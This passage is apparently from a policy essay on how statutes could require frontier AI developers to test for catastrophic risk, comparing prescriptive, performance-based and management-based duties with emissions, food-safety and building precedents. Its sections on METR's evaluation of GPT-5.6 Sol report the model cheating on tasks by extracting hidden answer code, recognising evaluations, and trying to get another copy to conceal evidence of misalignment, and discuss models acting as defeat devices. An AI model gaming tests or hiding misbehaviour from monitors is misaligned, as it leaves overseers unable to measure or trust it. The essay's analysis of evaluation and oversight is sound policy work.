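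FrontierMath may exaggerate the problem, because developers compete to do well in mathematics and have no such reason to chase high scores in virology. Saturation, when a test can no longer separate the strongest models, also matters less in a safety test than in a contest. An exam on which every new model scores 98% still shows whether a model is above 50%, though running it is a poor use of money.

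The instructions for running the test become outdated in a more dangerous way, because they can make the filed score understate what a model can do. A token limit or harness that suits this year's models may hold back next year's. If a statute had fixed Epoch's original token budget, developers would have had to keep using it after it became too small for newer models.

A statute could avoid some of this by requiring "the current version" of a test that an outside body maintains. The legislature would then be delegating part of its rule to that body and would need to look at who funds it. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, and AI laboratories are among ARC Prize's donors.

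### Prescribing a procedure instead

Defenders of prescription can reply that the law need not name a test at all. It can fix the conditions under which testing happens. Such a clause might require a developer to:

- spend at least 30 days testing the release version of a model before launch;
- give an outside evaluator access during that time, including to a copy without refusal training;
- keep the transcripts and settings of every evaluation for five years;
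- report any change to a published score, with the reason, within seven days.

The last item adapts a suggestion from Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, who told Fortune that companies should say what changed when they revise a published figure. TNW relays his comment along with Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five metrics in its Astra launch post after publishing it.

All four requirements are prescriptive because they dictate specific actions, and a developer can violate them regardless of how its model scores. The EU's Code of Practice contains procedural details of this kind. A legislature could have enacted the list in July 2025 and kept it unchanged through everything that happened to Tier 4, because none of the requirements depends on a particular set of questions or harness. The list would also keep most of the enforcement advantage, since an official can count days and ask for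 transcripts without judging the science.

Procedures go out of date more slowly than tests, but the numbers in them still need updating. ARC Prize's written policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, and every Astra run in its results cost more than that. Thirty days of testing could likewise become too short if evaluations begin to use longer tasks.

The larger weakness is that prescribing a procedure does little to control the quality of the testing. An outside evaluator could spend the 30 days on plain prompts, record everything faithfully and report 38%. The law could rule that out only by adding a standard for the quality of the test or setting a result that the model must meet.

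## Performance-based duties: the law sets the result

A performance-based duty sets a result that the model must meet and lets the developer decide how to meet it. The earlier draft of this type banned a release if volunteers using the model outperformed volunteers using web search by more than 5 percentage points.

### A limit with a measure, and a duty without one

Performance-based rules vary in how precisely they define the required result. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004) compare a loose and a tight rule for plants beside a railway line. The loose rule requires the railway to keep the plants from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view, and the tight rule requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. An inspector can enforce the tight rule with a tape measure, but the inspector and the railway may disagree in good faith about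 whether a plant violates the loose one.

A general duty sets no measure, but it covers dangers that nobody listed. An example is the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which New York deleted from the RAISE Act before the Act took effect. A developer whose model helps with nerve agents could violate that ban even if the model met a limit on help with viruses.

The legislature also has to decide how close to the final harm to set the limit. It could limit deaths, successful attacks, the gap in a volunteer trial or the score on an exam. Each step away from deaths makes the result easier to measure before release, but weaker evidence about the harm the law is meant to prevent.

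### The regulator must be able to measure the result

A performance-based rule works only if the regulator can measure the result, or a reliable proxy for it, at an acceptable cost. Factory emissions meet this condition because a monitor in the chimney can record them continuously. Coglianese and colleagues point out that nuclear meltdowns do not, because they are too rare to measure and engineers have to predict them. The regulator must then decide which predictions to accept. If it dictates the modelling method in detail, many of the drawbacks of a prescriptive rule return.

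Catastrophic risk from AI, like the risk of a nuclear meltdown, is hard to measure directly, so a law would need to set limits on a proxy. American meat inspection shows how much knowledge this requires. *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes* (May, 2004) reports that government laboratories test meat samples for Salmonella against an enforceable standard, while plants run their own E. coli tests against criteria that the government cannot enforce. Scientists had studied Salmonella closely enough to set limits for different foods, but they had no corresponding data on E. coli. Tests for biological-weapon risk currently resemble the E. coli case, because nobody has established how much a higher score on a virology exam increases the danger.

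The volunteer trial is a better proxy than an exam, but it is expensive because it needs many participants. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the earlier example's 8-point gap (30% against 22%) runs from about −4 to +20 points, which is consistent with either a harmless model or one far over the limit. Reducing the margin of error to ±5 points would take nearly 600 people per group.

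### Showing that a failure is rare

Safeguard tests are cheaper, because software can make many attempts to defeat a filter. Suppose a law requires the developer to show that its safeguards fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts to obtain weapon instructions. Testers make n attempts and the safeguards hold every time. If every attempt has the same probability p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that brings this chance down to 5%:

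(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Setting 3/n equal to 1/10,000 gives n = 30,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer then needs about 47,000 attempts. Even a developer with much better safeguards, whose true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 attempts.

If each attempt cost $1, the test would cost $30,000, which any frontier developer could afford. If an expert had to check each answer, or each attempt were a long task for an AI agent, an attempt might cost $1,000 and the test $30 million.

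The bigger difficulty is that attempts on an AI model are rarely independent. Testers tend to devise a limited number of attack strategies and produce many variants of each. The 30,000 attempts might be 300 variants of each of 100 strategies. If the model treats all variants of a strategy alike, those attempts amount to only 100 independent observations, and the upper bound is 3%. Partial similarity also reduces the effective number of attempts. Statisticians commonly correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per strategy and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 300 and ρ = 0.1, the 30,000 attempts are equivalent to about 970 independent ones. The upper bound is then roughly 1 in 320, about thirty times weaker than the law requires.

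The attempts also do not represent what happens after release. The bound applies only to the kinds of attack that the testers tried, in the proportions they used. An attacker searches for a prompt that works rather than picking one at random from that mixture, and can then reuse it or post it online. Another 30,000 attempts of the same kind would tighten the bound without making it more relevant to such an attacker.

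### A 24-hour limit applied to GPT-5.6 Sol

A limit on what a model can do raises a further problem, because somebody has to decide what counts as doing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, publishes a measure called the 50% time horizon. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Suppose a statute banned the release of any model with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours on METR's software tasks. (The limit is invented.)

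METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that the model often cheated. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

| Scoring of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
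|---|---|---|---|
| As failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Lawful |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Unlawful |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not reported | Unlawful |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the lowest figure is roughly level with that of an earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Both reported intervals include 24 hours, so the result would be in doubt even if everyone agreed on the scoring.

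A legislature could choose how to score cheating, but each option has a drawback. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a shorter time horizon, so its developer benefits from a trait the public has reason to fear. If cheating counts as success, the law credits the model with tasks it may be unable to do. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of its most informative long tasks. METR also believes that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a change in wording could move a model across the legal limit.

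METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That seems a sensible way to handle a bad measurement, but a statute with a fixed limit of 24 hours would not allow it.

METR also depended on OpenAI for access, including to the model's unedited reasoning. It worked under a confidentiality agreement that would have let OpenAI block conclusions based on non-public information, and it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator enforcing a limit would need access that the developer could not withdraw.

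### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Emissions law had advantages that an AI regulator lacks: a well-understood pollutant, a numerical limit and an instrument to measure it. Volkswagen still evaded it for nearly seven years. The company programmed its diesel engines to run cleanly when connected to laboratory monitors and to switch to another mode on the road. In that mode, they emitted more than 40 times the permitted amount, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*. The scandal broke in 2015 and led to a $14.7 billion judgment against the company.

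*The Law of the Test* (2017), the longer study that Coglianese and Nash draw on, examines how makers of truck engines had already used the same method in the 1990s. Their engines met the standard at the speeds and loads that the test covered, but saved fuel on the open road by polluting more. The trucks emitted over a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides, which may have contributed to more than 4,100 early deaths. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sued the manufacturers in 1998, and they agreed to pay $83 million. Coglianese and Nash conclude that the agency could easily have anticipated Volkswagen's deception.

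Volkswagen cheated even though the law already prohibited "defeat devices", equipment that turns emission controls down outside the test, as The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* notes. The current rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibition of defeat devices*, also allows the EPA to look for these devices by testing vehicles in conditions that drivers would normally encounter. *VW defeat devices*, from the clean transport research group ICCT, argues that regulators need to do such testing rigorously and outside the approval process.

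### Models that recognise a test

An AI model could defeat a test in a similar way if it recognised that it was being evaluated and behaved better than usual or hid an ability. Such recognition is already happening. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also shared incidents with METR in which the model tried to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment (behaviour at odds with its developer's intentions).

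The comparison with a defeat device is less certain. Sol's known cheating made it look more capable, whereas a defeat device makes a dangerous product look safe. An AI model would do the equivalent by deliberately scoring low on the virology exam, and METR does not report that Sol did anything like that. METR's evidence shows that a model can notice a test and reason about it, which a defeat device must be able to do, but that ability alone does not make a model a defeat device.

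The comparison with Volkswagen also fails on responsibility. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the test, so a ban on defeat devices targeted a deliberate act. A model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it. A statute could forbid developers to train a model to behave differently under evaluation, but a developer could comply in good faith and still release a model that behaves differently when tested.

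Road testing is also harder to copy for AI models. An investigator can drive a car along an ordinary street and measure the same gas that the laboratory measured. A developer can monitor how people use a released model, but it can't safely wait to see whether someone builds a weapon with it. Testers can make an evaluation look more like ordinary use, but a more capable model may be better at detecting the difference.

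AI evaluators can read a model's written reasoning, an advantage the EPA did not have. METR credits OpenAI for not training against this reasoning, since such training could lead a model to hide its intentions. METR is also somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI's monitoring to catch it. It would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer faults, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A legal limit could increase this risk. If suspicious reasoning can block a release, the developer has a financial motive to train it away, and the regulator would then see less of it without knowing whether the model had become safer.

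### New Zealand's leaky buildings

A performance-based rule can also fail because hardly anyone checks the result. New Zealand replaced its prescriptive building rules with a performance-based code that took effect in January 1993. Builders could use new methods if tests, expert advice or comparisons with approved documents showed that they met the code. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* recounts that from the mid-1990s many chose a Mediterranean style with no eaves and a continuous outer skin of plaster or fibre cement. Behind the skin there was often untreated timber and no cavity for water to drain away. Rain got in and the frames rotted. PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that between 22,000 and 89,000 homes had such problems, and that repairs would cost NZ$11.3 billion in 2008 prices if 42,000 homes were affected.

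May blames the way New Zealand checked performance rather than the idea of setting results. Official reviews found that the code had no objective for providing shelter and gave too little detail about keeping moisture out. Neither local councils nor private certifiers could judge whether unfamiliar cladding would work, and the Act did not require inspections during construction. Developers could also choose between a council and a private certifier, which encouraged them to compete for work by lowering their standards. Vancouver and parts of the United States had similar problems with cladding under more prescriptive codes, but May thinks such codes made officials more likely to act before the problems became a crisis.

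Some economists doubt that the reform was a failure. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, cite Layton's rough estimate that the net cost was about NZ$1.4 billion in 1991 terms. A gain in building productivity of 1.8% a year would have offset it. They think a more basic fault was that the Act had no plan for large losses that fall on a few people. Many of the builders' companies had disappeared by the time the damage emerged, so much of the bill fell on councils and taxpayers. In 2004 the government moved part of the way back to prescription.

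This defence is harder to make for catastrophic risk, because owners can repair a rotten house, but cheaper AI models would not make up for a pandemic. The inspection problem applies more directly to AI, since developers who could pick their own evaluators would have the same reason as New Zealand's builders to pick a lenient one. Zuccollo and Hensen also describe how the industry changed the cladding, the timber and the design separately, gradually removing a house's protection against water. A developer could similarly weaken several safeguards one at a time, each with little effect on its own, so a regulator would need to retest the whole system after changes.

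### The case for setting a result anyway

Defenders of performance-based rules value them because firms can look for the cheapest way to comply and the rules can still work when technology changes. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research institute, argues that well-crafted performance standards are often more effective and efficient than rules about design. In the volunteer trial, a developer that found a way to remove dangerous virology from its training data could use it without waiting for a legislature to approve it. But firms have to work out their own solutions, and Coglianese and colleagues note that some would rather be told what to do. This burden matters more for small businesses than for AI developers with revenue above $500 million.

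A related proposal is for the government to publish a risk threshold, meaning a numerical limit on added risk. Suppose the limit is an increase of 0.001 in the expected number of mass-casualty biological attacks per year. If ten people a year seriously attempt one, and a model raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number rises by 0.01, ten times the limit. If only one person tries, the rise is exactly at the limit. Testers cannot learn how many people would try by evaluating a model, and they could not detect a change from 0.1% to 0.2% in a trial with volunteers. A risk threshold is therefore a poor rule to enforce directly. Regulators would mainly use it as a public basis for choosing a limit that testers can check, such as the 5-point gap.

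Publishing the number would also make elected officials responsible for a choice that developers now make. OpenAI, for example, sets its own thresholds, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol "High" for biological and chemical risk but below "High" for AI self-improvement. Officials might not want that responsibility. May cites a survey of people who help write American building codes, in which only 20% were comfortable naming an acceptable loss of life.

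Targets for safeguards are more practical, provided they are modest. If a law required filters to stop 99% of the dangerous requests in a secret government set, a filter that stopped all of 300 independent test requests would show compliance with 95% confidence. Someone who made 100 independent attempts against a filter that stops 99% of them would still have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, so the law would also need a rule about blocking persistent users. Another possible target is for the safeguards to withstand 40 hours of attack by a paid outside team. Whatever the target, a developer that meets it has little legal reason to do better.

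Even Coglianese and Crum, who prefer management-based regulation of AI, accept performance tests for some products. They suggest that such standards might suit not only car brakes but also a foundation model that a company uses for a single task, such as checking legal citations. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which call for testing against metrics set in advance, rely on a similar idea. Performance tests become less adequate as a model's uses expand. For example, a restaurant's ordering assistant may pass every test of order accuracy and then give a customer a fatal answer about an allergy.

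As with named tests, their objection is weaker against a limit on one well-studied danger than against a set of limits meant to make a general-purpose model safe. For general-purpose models, they want the law to require developers to set and maintain their own performance standards.

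## Management-based duties: the developer writes and follows its own testing plan

A management-based duty requires a developer to write its own testing plan and, usually, to follow it. The law lists the questions the plan must answer, and the developer supplies the answers.

### The parts of a plan, in a sausage plant and an AI laboratory

The best-known model for such duties is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), the system behind the 1996 rule for American meat plants. FSIS's *HACCP Principles* (2021), a training paper from the US meat inspection agency, presents its seven principles as guidance. The binding version is in the federal regulations, in eCFR's *Hazard Analysis and HACCP Plan*. The table applies the seven steps to a plant that makes cooked sausages and to a developer that tests for biological-weapon risk. (Both plans are invented.)

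| Step | Sausage plant | AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse hazards | Chart the process and find that bacteria in raw meat could survive it | List the ways a model could help a weapon maker, and run the virology exam with full elicitation |
| Choose control points | The cooker | The filters on the model's answers |
| Set limits | 70°C at the centre for two minutes | Filters are compulsory above an exam score of 50%, and must stop 99% of dangerous requests |
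| Monitor | Measure the temperature of every batch | Repeat the exam after each round of training, and test the filters weekly |
| Correct | Hold the batch and repair the cooker | Restrict access, find out why the filters failed and fix them |
| Keep records | Write down the actual temperatures | Keep the settings, scores and full transcripts |
| Verify | Calibrate the thermometer and reassess the plan every year | Have an outside team repeat the exam, and reassess the plan every year |

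The virology exam belongs mostly to the first step. A score of 55% is like finding bacteria in the raw meat, because it shows that the developer needs a control. The safeguard test is like the thermometer, because it shows whether the control works. A plan with only capability tests therefore covers little more than the hazard analysis.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes recognisable versions of several steps in management-based regulation. Under it, OpenAI tracks three areas of danger, including biological and chemical capabilities. According to The Decoder, a danger qualifies only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible, and OpenAI puts less understood dangers in a separate research category. OpenAI documents a model's capabilities and safeguards in reports and bases its approval decisions on them.

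The meat rule gives plants less freedom than OpenAI gives itself. A plant must control every hazard that a prudent operator would control, including those that are hard to measure. Its limits must meet any performance standard set by the inspection agency, so it cannot choose too low a cooking temperature, whereas OpenAI sets its thresholds without any such minimum. If the plant does not carry out its plan, the law may treat its meat as adulterated, which would keep it off the market.

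### Four choices that make the duty strong or weak

Two laws that both require a testing plan can have very different effects. Coglianese and Lazer examine four choices that produce the difference: whether the firm must follow its plan, how closely the law specifies the plan's contents, whether a regulator approves the plan in advance, and who checks on the firm afterwards.

They model the firm's side of the first choice as a two-stage decision. The firm first decides whether to plan, at a cost C. Planning reveals M, the gain or loss from carrying out the plan, and the firm then decides whether to carry it out. The law can add an expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it) of P₁ for not planning and P₂ for planning without following through. The firm carries out its plan if M > −P₂. It plans if the value it expects from the second stage, minus C, is greater than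 −P₁.

If firms tend to profit from carrying out their plans, the law need only require planning. Massachusetts took this approach with its Toxics Use Reduction Act, which requires factories to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but not to adopt them. If carrying out the plan would cost the firm money, the law must require the firm to do that as well. Coglianese and Lazer think most problems need both mandates. Food safety is one example, because investigators often cannot trace contaminated food to a particular plant.

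Rules on testing for dangerous abilities probably need to require developers both to run the tests and to follow their plans. Suppose a virology exam costs $200,000 and gives the developer information worth $500,000 for improving its product. The developer would run it voluntarily. Now suppose a law requires the developer to follow its plan but does not require it to test. If there is a 10% chance that the score will cross the threshold and cause a delay costing $20 million, the expected value of the exam becomes $500,000 − $200,000 − $2,000,000, or −$1.7 million, so the developer is better off skipping it. Coglianese and Lazer warn of this perverse effect. In this example, the law can prevent it only if skipping the exam carries an expected penalty above $1.7 million.

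The penalty for ignoring the plan has to be even larger, because once the score has crossed the threshold, the developer saves $20 million by releasing the model anyway instead of delaying it. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not deter that by itself, although a lawsuit could also damage the company's reputation. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, even a 10% chance of the EU's maximum fine of €300 million would outweigh the cost of the delay.

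A law can specify the plan's contents loosely or tightly. Massachusetts requires an evaluation of "appropriate" technologies, while the US Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that a plant's operating instructions must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. If an AI law required only appropriate testing, a developer could defend its plain run and its score of 38%, and an official would have little basis for objecting. A law that fixed the exam, the harness and the threshold would in effect be prescriptive.

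Between these extremes, a law can require the plan to state its tests, elicitation methods, thresholds and responses for each danger without dictating what they are. FSIS took this approach in 1998, explaining that a plan could not refer to good manufacturing practices instead of stating its own limits and procedures. The same principle would rule out a testing plan that merely promised to follow industry best practice. Regulators can also publish detailed but non-binding guidance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for fish processors, and a processor that prefers other measures must show scientifically that they are adequate. The risk is that firms come to treat the guidance as binding.

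Canada approves fish processors' plans in advance, but the United States does not, apparently because the FDA lacks the resources. Coglianese and Lazer think early involvement by regulators is most useful when the criteria for a good plan are unclear, or when firms are tempted to treat planning as a formality. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. Officials would also have few plans to read, so the usual objection that there are too many does not apply. Only a few companies have both a frontier model and revenue above $500 million, whereas the American rule on hazardous chemical processes covers more than 25,000 facilities. However, officials who do not understand elicitation might approve a bad plan, and a slow approval process would tie developers to outdated tests. Coglianese and Crum mention approval as an option for AI tools whose design or training data has already caused problems.

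Someone also has to check that the developer follows its plan. The FDA inspected fish processors once a year, while the Department of Agriculture keeps inspectors in meat plants continuously. An occasional visit is enough to confirm that a firm has installed a refrigerator, but staff may clean the work surfaces properly only when an inspector is there. Elicitation is more like cleaning, because an inspector who visits once a year could not tell how hard the testers had tried months earlier unless they kept full transcripts. The same inspector could easily confirm that the developer has a secure server for its model weights. The law can delegate the checking to private auditors, who may have more expertise than officials. But an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the developer chooses and pays it, and the regulator then has to watch both the auditor and the developer.

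### Testing the argument on frontier AI

Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for management-based rules when the regulator cannot measure outcomes cheaply, which makes performance-based rules impractical, and firms vary too much or change too fast for prescriptive ones. Even then, the regulator must be able to judge how well firms plan and make them carry out their plans.

Coglianese and Crum apply this reasoning to AI, arguing mainly that AI varies too much for any regulator to write specific rules for everything. Models differ in design and use, and their harms differ too, from a hiring program that favours men to a social media feed that shows a teenager posts about suicide. Coglianese and Crum would therefore require each company to document its system's uses, identify possible failures, and keep testing and revising its safeguards. They suggest that an outside review of such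 a plan might have led to more night-time tests of a self-driving car that killed a woman crossing a street at night in Arizona in 2018, while the company was testing it.

Differences among companies are a weak reason for leaving frontier testing to developers. The rule on hazardous chemical processes covers businesses as different as drug companies and wastewater plants, and the FDA observed that no two juice processors use the same ingredients, techniques and facilities. By contrast, the duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act fall mainly on a few large companies that build broadly similar models and test for the same few dangers, so one virology exam could work for all of them. Their models have many uses, but most, such as writing recipes or checking contracts, have little to do with catastrophic risk.

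However, Coglianese and Lazer count a sector as uniform only if its technology is also stable over time. Frontier AI technology is not stable, as shown by how quickly FrontierMath became outdated. Fast change makes fixed tests a poor choice, and catastrophes are too rare to measure. These two facts are enough to make the case for management-based rules, whether or not the sector is varied.

Fast change justifies less freedom for developers than variety among firms would. A regulator facing thousands of dissimilar firms would need thousands of rules. If the firms are few and similar but change quickly, it needs a small number of rules that it revises often. An agency with expert staff could maintain a shared set of tests for all frontier developers and leave the rest of the testing plan to them. Fast change is a good reason to let developers update their methods, but not to let each choose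 its own minimum standard.

Developers know more than regulators about their own models. They can test early versions, remove refusal training and look for settings that raise a score. But Coglianese and Crum point out that developers are often surprised by what their tools can do. The two use this to argue against prescriptive rules, since a regulator could hardly predict better, but it also means that a developer's own plan may miss a danger. Government agencies may know more than a software company about who is trying to build weapons and what those people lack. A law could use both kinds of knowledge by requiring developers to consult such agencies when they write their plans.

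A regulator must also be able to tell a good plan from a bad one, and this condition is harder to meet. Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge that the circumstances that stop a government from setting technical or performance standards may also stop it from recognising good management. American meat inspection gives some reason for optimism, because experts there could evidently find the faults in plans. Their in-depth reviews of 47 plants in 2000–01 found significant violations in 44, mostly because the hazard analysis was incomplete. But they had reviewed less than 1% of plants. The inspectors who worked in the plants every day could judge only whether staff followed the plan, and officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they might need five more years to review every plan.

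A regulator of frontier AI would receive few enough plans that it could review each one in depth. It could easily spot a plan that lacked a threshold or a test of the filters. Judging whether the threshold should be 50% or 60% would be much harder, because nobody has established how exam scores relate to real attacks.

The argument also assumes that firms want their plans to work. Coglianese and Crum say that firms are generally better placed than regulators to understand the problems their tools cause, "assuming they have the right incentives". That is a large assumption for AI developers. A developer whose model helped to start an epidemic would probably be ruined, as a food company that poisons its customers would be, but it can lose no more than everything it has, however many people die. It therefore has less reason than the public to guard against a very large disaster. The drawbacks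 of thorough testing, such as a delayed release, are also immediate, while the disaster may never happen.

### Paper compliance, self-chosen limits and rivals

The standard objection to management-based rules is that firms will comply only on paper. Coglianese himself warns in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, a Regulatory Review essay adapted from his 2023 article, that firms may start out conscientiously and then let their assessments become "rote paperwork exercises". A developer could copy most of its last report, run the virology exam with plain prompts, file the 38% result and still complete every section of the form.

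Coglianese and Lazer point out that a firm gains little by writing down a hazard that inspectors would never find for themselves, especially if it is expensive to fix. The expertise that justifies letting the firm write the plan also lets it hide the hazard. Checking records is an imperfect safeguard because the firm keeps them. In about half of the FDA's visits to fish processors, the product line under inspection was not running, so the inspector could only review the paperwork.

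Audits and whistleblower protections make it riskier for firms to comply only on paper. For AI, a regulator could also have an independent team repeat a sample of each developer's tests, which would expose weak tests without the regulator having to investigate motives. Even analysis done grudgingly may do some good, because managers who are forced to study a problem sometimes find solutions that also benefit the firm. Studies of other industries have linked required plans to lower risks, although the long-term evidence is less clear.

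Another objection is that developers choose their own limits. In April 2025, OpenAI reduced the thresholds in its framework from four (Low, Medium, High and Critical) to two (High and Critical), according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a danger, saying that the risks did not fit its criteria. Mowshowitz rejects that reasoning. He also thinks the lower thresholds helped people compare models, though he grants that one could call them non-functional. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, finds the new structure more sensible but says that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because its sections on safeguards generally do not say how much assurance OpenAI needs.

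A legal duty to follow the plan would not have prevented such changes if the developer could amend the plan at will. A developer whose model scored 55% could raise its threshold from 50% to 60% and then comply. To prevent this, the law could require a waiting period for amendments, or apply the old threshold to any model the developer has already tested.

Making the plan binding may also lead developers to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. According to OpenAI (2026), the Preparedness Framework is the foundation for this document and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI may have had other reasons for writing two documents, but any company that can be sued over its published plan has a motive to leave out its more ambitious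 practices.

Coglianese and Lazer note, in defence of self-chosen limits, that managers tend to see their own organisation's rules as reasonable and may therefore obey them more willingly. Developers do sometimes apply their limits cautiously, without waiting for proof that a model has crossed them. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

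Competition puts pressure on developers to loosen the limits they set for themselves. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI's 2025 revision allows it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is defensible because one company's restraint may protect nobody once a rival has released a system with the same dangerous ability. But if every developer adopted this clause, the least careful one would set the standard for all of them.

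A duty to write and follow a plan does not solve this problem, because it binds each developer only to its own plan. It may even disadvantage the more cautious company. The state could sue a developer for ignoring its 50% threshold while a rival lawfully released a similar model with a 70% threshold. Publishing the plans would let customers and officials compare them, which might embarrass the rival into doing better.

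A common minimum standard would be more dependable. Developers would still write their own plans, but none could set a threshold higher than the regulator's, just as a meat plant's limits must satisfy the inspection agency's standards. The regulator would need clear legal authority to set this standard. In 2001 a US appeals court held that the Department of Agriculture's Salmonella standards exceeded its powers, partly because they measured contamination already in the meat when it reached the plant. An AI regulator would also have to justify the threshold it chose, with no better evidence than it would have for a performance-based limit.

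## What required risk plans achieved in other industries

Most research on the effects of management-based rules covers frequent harms, such as chemical pollution and food poisoning. The best studies find that these harms fell. There is much less evidence on rare disasters, such as refinery explosions and oil platform fires, which more closely resemble catastrophic AI risk.

### Toxic releases in 14 states

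The clearest evidence comes from state laws on toxic chemicals. Massachusetts passed its Toxics Use Reduction Act in 1989, some years after residents of Woburn blamed contamination for a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe the law as a compromise in which industry accepted compulsory planning because campaigners seemed likely to win outright bans on many chemicals. A state-authorised planner must certify each factory's plan, but the factory does not have to carry it out.

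Fourteen states adopted laws of this kind. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants and compared changes at plants under a planning law with changes at other plants. Plants under the laws cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to adopt source reduction, meaning changes that create less toxic waste in the first place. Early results reported in Coglianese and Nash's *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* put the extra reduction in releases at nearly 60,000 pounds.

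Toxic releases could have fallen even without planning laws. In 1986 Congress required firms throughout the country to report their releases publicly, and some managers were shocked to find their companies near the top of the list of polluters. That shock affected plants with and without a planning law, so Bennear's comparison of the two groups should largely remove its effect.

The comparison cannot account for every difference between the states. Massachusetts passed its law under strong public pressure, which might have made factories cleaner even if the law had not required plans. Weight is also a crude measure of harm, since a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another.

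The plants also reported their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* compares states whose programmes differed in adoption date and content, and finds strong evidence that such programmes can affect pollution. But closer monitoring can push reported releases up or down, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. For example, a factory that expects a check might correct an old underestimate, so its reported pollution would rise while its real pollution fell.

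### Food poisoning after hazard plans

In 2001 the FDA required juice makers to adopt hazard plans like those of meat plants. Minor and Parrett (2017), in *The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration’s Final Juice HACCP*, estimate that the rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. They used official data on foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 and a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that illnesses from juice fall by 600 a year after the rule, while illnesses from comparable products outside the rule fall by 100. The method credits the rule with the difference, 500. (These figures are invented.)

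The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. Outbreaks vary greatly in size, so a single large one shortly before the rule could make its effect look bigger than it was. The juice rule also combines management-based requirements with a performance standard. Processors must reduce the most relevant dangerous microbe by a factor of 100,000, so the total fall in illness doesn't show how much the plans contributed.

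Meat has the same problem, because the 1996 rule combined hazard plans with cleaning procedures and tests for bacteria. In *The Interplay of Regulation and Marketing Incentives in Providing Food Safety*, Ollinger and Moore (2009) attribute the safety of American meat to process rules, performance rules and steps that managers take for commercial reasons, such as investing in equipment. Their "process rules" include sanitation tasks, so even a large effect of those rules would not show that planning works. *The Impact of Market Mechanisms and HACCP Regulation on Food Safety Quality* suggests that market pressure and flexible rules such as HACCP improved meat and poultry safety more than less flexible rules did.

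Oysters are the critics' best example. Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* argues that the FDA's seafood rule did nothing about the main hazard, contaminated raw shellfish, and that illnesses from oysters had almost doubled by 2011. The doubling is weak evidence without a comparison group, since people may have eaten more oysters or doctors may have reported more cases. The more persuasive argument is that raw oysters go through no processing step, such as cooking, that would remove the contamination, so the plan has no control point.

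### Explosions and platform fires

A chemical disaster at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. American chemical plants had more than a dozen accidents during the 1980s that could have been similarly disastrous, according to Coglianese and Nash. With such catastrophes in mind, Congress added accident planning to the Clean Air Act in 1990. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration adopted its process safety management standard in 1992, and the EPA followed with its own rule in 1996. Both agencies require plants to assess their risks, develop procedures to prevent accidents and keep improving their management.

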